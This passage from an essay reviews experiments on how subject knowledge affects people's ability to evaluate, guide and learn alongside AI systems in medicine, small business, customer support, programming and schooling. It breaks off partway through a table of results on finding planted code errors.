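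Using a program to detect aneurysms could become expensive if radiologists felt obliged to follow up every mark with another scan. Kim and colleagues suppose that 2% of people have an aneurysm, and that a program detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of people without one. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162. Only about one flagged person in ten would have an aneurysm (the paper says one in nine), and the extra scans for the rest would be unnecessary.

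### Rejecting advice that is right

Besides accepting wrong AI output, professionals can reject correct output. Subject knowledge might make wrongful rejection more likely, because someone with a firm expectation has more reason to reject an answer that contradicts it.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference for either residents or attendings, who are fully trained physicians.

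A physician who had copied GPT-4's answers would apparently have scored much higher than most of her colleagues, but Goh and colleagues did not measure how often physicians saw a correct diagnosis and rejected it. Many physicians may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers carefully developed the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone. GPT-4 may also have scored higher because the scoring gave points for listing findings for and against each of three diagnoses, which a chatbot can do thoroughly in seconds.

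Xu and colleagues' results give a better idea of how often this happens, although they emphasise the physicians' resistance to errors. The AI's prediction was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases. With its help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases and among their top three in about 60%. Even if the AI was right in all of that 60%, it was also right in about another 19% of cases, in which the physician left the right diagnosis off her list.

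The physicians who tended to resist the AI's wrong advice therefore also tended to resist its correct advice. They may have judged each suggestion on its merits and often been wrong, or they may have given the AI little weight in general. In either case, resisting wrong advice doesn't show that a person can tell it from correct advice.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on that result when the people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better.

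More recent trials have found better results than Goh and colleagues did, at least compared with physicians working without AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and Chen, reports on 70 clinicians who used a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. The system combined the clinician's assessment with its own and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% accurate when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for those who used traditional resources. These clinicians had no more medical knowledge than those in Goh's trial, so the way the system presented disagreements may have helped them use what they knew.

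Doctors using AI can outperform unaided doctors more easily than they can outperform the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### When a reviewer improves on the AI

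A little algebra shows why the same expert can improve one system's answers and spoil another's. Let p be the share of answers that the AI gets right. Let d be the share of its wrong answers that a reviewer replaces with right ones, and f the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The share of final answers that are right is then:

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × d

This is higher than p only if d ÷ f is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). If the AI is right half the time, the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects only has to be larger than the share of its right answers that she spoils. If it is right 90% of the time, the first share must be more than nine times the second, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times.

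The teaching experts flagged 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. Suppose a reviewer with these rates replaces every answer she flags, and her replacement is right exactly when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she raises accuracy to about 76%. If it is right 90% of the time, she lowers accuracy to about 85%. At about 81%, her changes have no net effect. Her knowledge is the same in each case, but when the AI is more accurate, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

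This fits the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found. It also suggests that reviewers of a very accurate system should rarely overrule it on their judgement alone. They can still be useful if they flag doubtful answers for a further test or a second opinion, because a false alarm then wastes time rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

An expert's knowledge helps most when the expert and the AI tend to make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that the AI did better than people when the signs of a disease were subtle, and worse when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. A doctor who knew this could rely more on her own judgement in the latter cases. Knowing the AI's weaknesses would be tool knowledge, but she would also need subject knowledge to recognise a symptom as atypical.

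How much AI helps also depends on how easily the expert can check its suggestions. Sánchez compares GPT-4's disappointing result with a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers. The AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when it points to a particular spot, because a radiologist can look there and decide. A doctor checking a complete diagnosis written in fluent prose has to do much the same reasoning as she would to make the diagnosis herself.

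Sánchez acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would help explain why wrong suggestions misled radiologists so badly in the 2023 mammogram experiment. A BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole image. It gives the radiologist no particular spot to check, so she can reject it only by trusting her own reading over the AI's.

### What years of experience stand for

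In most studies that group readers by experience, the more experienced readers are better at resisting wrong advice. Their greater knowledge may not be the reason, because experience brings other differences too. A radiologist with 18 years in the job is more confident than a first-year resident and more used to being right, and colleagues are less likely to question her. She may have seen several generations of software fail. People who were bad at the work may also have left it. Any of these could explain why she is more willing to overrule a machine.

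When the AI is right, a radiologist who is merely confident should reject its good advice as readily as bad advice, while one who knows more should reject mainly the bad. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study did not become less accurate with AI, and the advanced residents did at least as well as the early-stage ones when the estimates were correct. This is some evidence that knowledge matters and not just confidence, but it is weak because these readers were already so good that they could have ignored all the correct advice with little loss of accuracy.

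The studies also don't show which knowledge matters. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, but they had also trained for more years than the others. Their advantage might come from the rotation, from general experience of radiology, or from having learned to defend a decision to a senior colleague. None of these studies separately tested what participants knew, whereas LaCour and colleagues did test numeracy. Experience also doesn't guarantee that a skill will last. In one study, endoscopists working without AI found fewer growths after AI use had become routine than they had before.

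A better experiment would choose at random who is taught the relevant knowledge. In the aneurysm study, the program's false findings were all harmless features of blood vessels that can resemble an aneurysm, such as loops and small funnel-shaped widenings. Researchers could teach a random half of a group of residents to recognise these features in an afternoon, give the other half an equally long lesson on something else, and then show everyone the same marked scans. The two groups would have the same status and much the same confidence. If the first group dismissed more of the false marks and no more of the true ones, the lesson would be the likely reason.

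The experiments with radiologists measured what each reader decided alone. A beginner who gives in to a false mark when working alone might still get the right answer in a hospital, where she could order another scan or ask a neuroradiologist. To find out whether the knowledge is necessary, the researchers would also have to let some of the untaught residents do these things.

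## Experiments on asking and steering

In most experiments so far, the researchers chose the question and participants mainly had to judge the answer. Oakley and colleagues claim that people also need internal models to guide AI. Someone has to decide what to ask and what to tell the system before there is an answer to check.

Suppose a tenant in England asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit because of a stained carpet. The answer depends on how old the carpet is and whether the landlord put the deposit in an approved protection scheme. She may know both facts but leave them out because she doesn't realise they are relevant. Or she may ask only how to word an apology. If the chatbot tells her that she owes the price of a new carpet, she has to recognise that she should challenge this, since a landlord can't normally charge the full price of replacing an old one. A housing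 lawyer would probably include the relevant facts, ask the right question and catch the mistake without much effort.

### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people without medical training can get useful advice from a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

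In 2024 the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

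The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with what they mentioned in conversation with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition, in conversation | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

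Fewer than 34.5% of the people using these models named a relevant condition in their final answer. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. Fewer than 44.2% of the chatbot users chose the right course of action, about the same share as in the control group.

Some of the loss happened because participants gave the models incomplete descriptions. The models mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time when a participant described it. More of the loss came afterwards, since in at least half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant didn't name one at the end.

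Participants were poor at choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Because the scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, a participant who listed everything the chatbot mentioned would have had about a 69% chance of success.

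Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply. Participants had all the facts in front of them, but the scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts to pass on.

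Some of the failures also came from the models. In two conversations, a model focused on a single unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even a knowledgeable user would struggle to guide a system this inconsistent. However, some participants without medical training noticed that a model had gone wrong and steered it back.

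Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A doctor could therefore plausibly have given the chatbots more of the relevant information. The study shows that laypeople struggle, but it had no group of doctors using the same chatbots, so it doesn't show that medical knowledge would solve the problem. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians using GPT-4 also scored well below GPT-4 alone.

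All three models are now old. Newer ones know more medicine, but the old ones could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. Newer models would help more if they coped better with incomplete descriptions. An experiment registered on Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, could help separate these effects. Participants read one of 48 health vignettes, record a first guess, then use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine before giving a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether the tool corrected people's mistakes or made good guesses worse.

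Tests without human participants can't settle the matter. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing patients with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Even when a model is tested alone, its score depends on the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that question format affects how often health chatbots appear to misjudge urgency.

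### Business advice in Kenya

A person who asks for business advice has to decide what her problem is and how to describe it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. About half, chosen at random, could ask an AI adviser anything they liked over WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, had instructions about the kinds of businesses it would help, and usually answered with three to five suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide, which they seem to have largely ignored.

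On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit over the next two months, but it seems to have helped owners whose businesses had already been doing well and harmed the rest. The *Management Science* version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the adviser made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15% better. The gain is less certain, since the range of plausible effects for the stronger half just included zero in the working paper.

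Otis and colleagues found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions, which could have explained the difference in results. The weaker owners sent an average of 18.6 messages and the stronger ones 15.5, and their questions were similar in length and topic. They also trained a program to guess from an owner's messages whether the owner was in the stronger or weaker half. It was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better with the adviser's replies.

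The weaker and stronger owners did differ in what they acted on. When the researchers asked owners to describe recent changes to their business, 39% of the weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with the adviser. The stronger owners with the adviser described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. They were also more likely to mention the adviser's help, although nobody had asked about it.

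This supports the idea that owners chose different advice, but it doesn't prove that their choices caused the gains and losses. Otis and colleagues explored these explanations only after seeing the results, and they didn't show that the discounts lost anyone money. A program that can't tell the two groups' messages apart might also miss a small detail that made one question much better than another.

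Even if the explanation is right, the stronger owners didn't necessarily know more about business. They may have had more cash, a busier location or more loyal customers. Advice to rent out gaming accessories is of little use to someone who can't afford to buy any. The trial would be better evidence about knowledge if the researchers had first tested what the owners knew.

In both Kenya and the UK, then, people had more trouble choosing among an AI's suggestions than getting it to make useful ones. Choosing among suggestions is closer to evaluating AI output than to guiding it.

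### When the least skilled gain most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found the opposite pattern among 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American firms by text chat. The company gave them an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet.

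The assistant helped workers solve 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small fall in quality. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Managers mostly decided who got access first, but a small pilot in which the company chose workers at random gave similar results.

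These workers hardly had to guide the AI, because it read the customer's messages and suggested replies without being asked. Its makers had trained it on the company's past chats and given extra weight to those of the best workers, so it could suggest to a beginner what an experienced colleague would have said. When it had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion. Workers still used their own judgement, and on average followed only 38% of its suggestions.

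Workers may even have learned from the assistant. When technical failures stopped its suggestions, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Failures were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they are evidence against the idea that using AI early always keeps people from learning.

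The table sets out the main differences between the three studies.

| Study | Who decided what the problem was | What the AI had to go on | When a bad suggestion came to light | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | The researchers | What the participant typed | Never, during the study | Nobody, on average |
| Otis and colleagues | The business owner | What the owner typed, and general facts about Kenyan businesses | Weeks later, if at all | Probably the stronger owners |
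| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The customer | The whole chat, and the company's past chats | Often within the same chat | The least skilled workers |

A customer who still can't log in will tell the worker, who can then try something else. But a café owner who cuts her prices may need a month to see the result, and even then she won't know whether the price or the weather kept people away.

Otis and colleagues add that in earlier experiments the AI's suggestions were either nearly all good or nearly all bad, so people had little need to choose among them. Suppose an owner picks three of ten suggestions at random. If nine of the ten are good for her business, she will pick 2.7 good ones on average. If only three are good, she will pick 0.9 on average, while an owner who can tell which ones are good will pick all three.

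Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four other experiments in which AI helped the less skilled most. People wrote business documents, sat a law exam, programmed a web server and worked on consulting problems. The researchers set a definite task in each experiment, which fits the explanation. In the consulting experiment, AI could also make people worse at tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

Still, these studies differ in many other ways, including the country, the model and how the researchers measured success. "Low-skilled" also means different things in them. The weakest support workers had a job for trained people and a manager who coached them every week, whereas the UK participants mostly used whatever medical knowledge they had. To find out which difference matters, researchers could give some Kenyan owners an adviser that already had their accounts, and others the ordinary adviser.

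### Who succeeds with coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit files and run programs for a user. They can inspect a project themselves, and a crash makes the mistake obvious. If these features reduce the user's need for subject knowledge, beginners should do fairly well with coding agents.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Zoe Hitzig and her co-authors, analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

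A Claude model read each transcript and used a five-point scale to rate how much the user seemed to know about the task. Another rating recorded whether the session succeeded. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user confirming that the result worked.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
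| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The researchers compared sessions that involved the same kind of work, similar subjects and similar estimated value, so experts choosing easier tasks does not fully explain the gap. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit.

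The knowledge that mattered was often about the work itself rather than programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script must apply to reconcile the accounts. The agent writes the script, and she notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. This fits the finding in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) that agents masked differences in students' background skill.

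The expertise ratings have a serious weakness, though. They were based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so someone may have been rated a novice because the session went badly. Experts may also be more likely to run tests and save their code, which would give them more verified successes even if their results were no better. This second problem affects the smaller gap in partial success less. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that skilled workers get more from its product.

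Some of the apparent expertise could be knowledge of the tool, since people learn to give an agent precise instructions by using one. Practice also changes how people supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

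Users of coding agents often steer them. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The most common type of user, which the researchers call the "expert nitpicker", keeps to a stable goal and corrects the agent in detail.

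People objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Yet according to an automatic scanner, that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense if users mainly object to faults they can see, such as a broken button. A security flaw may have no effect until somebody exploits it.

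The controlled experiments are still small. In *ChatGPT*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) asked ten advanced students to change an unfamiliar program of about 35,000 lines. Three of the five who could use ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine of the ten got stuck, and ChatGPT sometimes helped those who had it and sometimes made things worse.

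### Letting the AI ask the questions

Users would have less need to know which facts matter if the AI asked for them. A patient can tell a doctor whether her headache came on within seconds without knowing why it matters. Similarly, a chatbot could ask the tenant how old her carpet was.

The customer-support study gives some reason to think this can work. The best workers asked more questions before offering a solution. The assistant learned from their chats, so it could suggest such questions to beginners. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from better questions.

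Developers are building similar tools for patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates systems that ask patients follow-up questions before recommending how urgently to seek care. One asks yes-or-no questions, which should be easy for laypeople to answer. But the evaluation used a language model to simulate patients, and simulated patients did far better than real ones in Bean and colleagues' study.

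Good questions would probably not have been enough in that study either. Suppose good questions had raised the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition from 69% to 95%. If participants had still reported such a condition only about half the time, about 46% of them would have named one, roughly the same share as in the control group, which had no chatbot. To do much better, participants would also have needed help choosing among the suggestions. For example, the chatbot could have committed to its best answer and explained how it differed from the others.

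In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users mostly had to notice misunderstandings after the work was done. More questions would catch some misunderstandings earlier, but only if the user could answer them. For example, an agent writing a script to reconcile accounts might ask whether to match payments by date or by invoice number. The accountant in Anthropic's example would know, but someone who had never kept accounts could only guess or ask the agent to decide.

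## Experiments on what people understand after AI does the work

An accountant can tell a coding agent how to match payments because she has kept accounts herself, but someone who starts the job with an agent may never get that practice. Oakley and colleagues worry that people who use AI early won't acquire the knowledge they need to check it. Researchers have often tested whether people learn less when AI does the work, but there is far less evidence on whether those who learn less then miss more of the AI's errors.

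### Websites that students didn't write

For *(Im)Paired Programming*, published in July 2026, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Each student was randomly assigned one of two AI assistants, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so the student had to write the program or adapt the snippets herself. Since both groups had AI, the experiment tests the effect of having AI write the code, not the effect of using AI at all.

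Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. They had to answer from memory, though some questions included short extracts.

| Question about the student's own code | Right answers with the agent | Right answers with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
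| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The gap was largest when students had to recognise which of two snippets came from their own code, where guessing would give 50%. This tests memory more than understanding, because both snippets do the same thing and someone could understand the program perfectly without knowing which one it contained. The questions about what a piece of code was for are more relevant to checking, because a person who doesn't know what a function should do can hardly judge whether it works.

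However, students with the agent were about as good as the others at predicting what would happen if the code changed. Bugs often amount to small changes in code, so this type of question may be the closest of the four to finding errors. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students with the agent learned how the website behaved but not how the code worked.

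The students had taken a quiz on web programming beforehand. Higher scorers built better websites among the students who used the chatbot. Among those who used the agent, quiz scores had no clear relationship to website quality but still predicted how well the students understood the code. A teacher could not have told from the finished websites alone which of the agent's users understood their code.

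The students then had 20 minutes to extend their websites, all with help from only the chatbot. They had to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and add a reset button. Those who had used the agent did about 4 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The agent's users understood their websites less well than the other group but extended them about as well. Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. The agent's users started with more complete websites, which the researchers' statistical model links to a gain of about 18 points. The model links their weaker understanding to a loss of about 20 points. These estimates are correlational, because the researchers could not assign understanding at random. A more careful student might both understand her code better and extend it better.

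Among the students who used the agent, seven accepted some of its edits one file at a time. They averaged 78% on the questions about their code, which was still below the average of the chatbot's users. Six accepted some edits just by typing their next request, and they averaged 62%. But the seven had also scored higher than the six on the first quiz, so careful review may not explain the difference.

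### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers had learned something they could use in other programs. They recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

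In early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so for the main study the researchers switched recruitment platforms and watched screen recordings.

The developers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and those without it about 65%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives 67% for the group without AI in its summary, and the paper also reports a 17% difference. But the gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The developers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent several minutes writing questions for it.

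The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether developers could find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. They plausibly attribute the larger gap to practice, since the developers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them on their own.

The researchers also sorted the developers with AI by how they had used it.

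| How the developer used AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
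| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Half of these 24 developers used AI in one of the last three ways. They averaged about 69%, no worse than the developers without AI, though the 86% comes from only two people. This fits the idea that people can learn with AI if they use it to understand what they are doing. But the developers chose how to use it, and some may have chosen according to how well they were already doing. Those who kept asking AI to fix their code were the slowest and had the lowest scores, perhaps because they were stuck and didn't know what else to do.

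### School mathematics, fractions and essays

The best-known experiment of this kind took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) studied nearly 1,000 pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also included input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

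Pupils with GPT Base got marks 48% higher than the textbook group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. These are relative differences, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and so learned less from the practice.

GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127%, far more than GPT Base, and largely avoided the later harm. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised on their own. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm without teaching pupils anything extra. A teacher can therefore infer little from practice marks, which more than doubled with no gain in what pupils could do alone.

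The loss can appear within a single session. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Slightly more than half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They did worse on those three than people who had worked alone, and gave up more readily. Twelve problems are too few to make anyone forget how fractions work, but the people without AI had practiced more by then, and the others may have become less willing to struggle with a hard problem.

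*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Aysa Fan, 2026) reviews this research. It reports that across the 1,222 people in that paper's experiments, access to AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The review also describes a study of 120 people by Barcaui. On a surprise test after 45 days, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied by traditional means.

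Oakley and colleagues rely partly on two studies of essay writing, which add less evidence. In one, a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, those with ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the researchers detected no difference in how much people learned about the subject.

Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity while 54 people wrote essays. According to Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between parts of the brain and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part in that last session, far too few to compare the groups reliably. Brain connectivity also doesn't measure knowledge, and weaker connectivity during writing may just mean that the task was easier.

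### Thinking before asking

If AI harms learning by replacing effort, people should learn more when they try a problem before they ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 people solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle had six objects and five clues about their order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again.

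In the middle stage, 42 people had no AI. The others could press a button as often as they liked, and each time a simulated AI that was always right showed them the position of one object. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each press.

People with the cheaper button pressed it 6.7 times on average, compared with 3.3 for people with the more expensive one. They also improved less. They placed 1.32 more objects correctly per minute in the last stage than in the first, compared with 1.66 more for people with the more expensive button and 1.95 more for people without AI. But these differences are weak evidence, because they are significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, which is less strict than the usual standard. In the last stage, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with the cheaper button took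 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI.

Wu and colleagues then measured the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working alone before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share improved more, while the number of times they pressed the button made no difference. This suggests that asking for help does little harm once someone has tried the problem. However, people chose when to ask, so those who waited longer may have improved more simply because they were more interested in the puzzles.

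Effort may also depend on whether people expect to need the knowledge. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and others in which offloading improved performance on a task but made people worse at an unexpected memory test. When people knew about the test and had to offload anyway, the harm almost disappeared. This may explain some of the website results, because Balepur and colleagues hadn't told students that they would have to answer questions about their code. It can't explain everything, because Shen and Tamkin's developers knew that a quiz was coming and those with AI still did worse, although the researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as possible.

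### When AI builds knowledge

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a test of the Gemini chatbot in 12 schools in Sierra Leone late in 2025. The test covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes used the chatbot in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The chatbot ran in a mode called Guided Learning, which mostly prompts pupils with questions, and only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution.

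Classes with Gemini did 0.26 standard deviations better on tests that an outside company wrote and ran. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance.

The chatbot was only part of what changed in these classes. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening questions, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results together. Google itself describes the teachers' role as essential. The trial therefore shows that AI can be part of lessons that build knowledge, but not that pupils would learn as much alone with a chatbot that gives them answers.

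Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google estimated that a pupil one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil one standard deviation below it would gain only about 0.06. Hirsch similarly argued that encyclopedias help most when the reader already knows a good deal. If AI tutors work the same way, pupils may need some subject knowledge before they can learn much more from AI.

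An experiment with patent lawyers supports the same conclusion. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that Autor and colleagues gave practising lawyers AI for three months, which improved the documents they drafted with it. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did very well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some junior lawyers and replaced it for others.

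AI can also help without doing any of the learner's work. Aysa Fan describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. The AI judged their attempts and gave advice, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test. Those who had studied with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and they kept most of that gain a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had asked it to write text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

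The average result across such studies is probably too favourable. One meta-analysis that the review cites put the benefit of AI in mathematics education at 0.42 standard deviations, but also found signs that disappointing results often go unpublished.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that people learn less about a task when AI gives them the solution. But when it asks questions, explains or comments on their own attempts, they can learn as much as they would without it, or more.

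### Finding errors afterwards

Most of these experiments ended with a quiz, an exam or another task. To link their results to who catches an AI's mistakes, researchers would also have to show the same people faulty AI output. The November 2026 experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to doing this.

The experimenters recruited 38 students, academics and professional developers, and gave each of them three short tasks in the programming language Java. Three people didn't finish, so the results cover the other 35. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chatbot and only read the description of the third. The experimenters randomly assigned the tasks to these conditions. They then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants, who had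 not known about this step beforehand, had to find the errors without running the code.

| Program | Planted errors found | Wrong markings, as a share of all markings | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 2 min 3 s |
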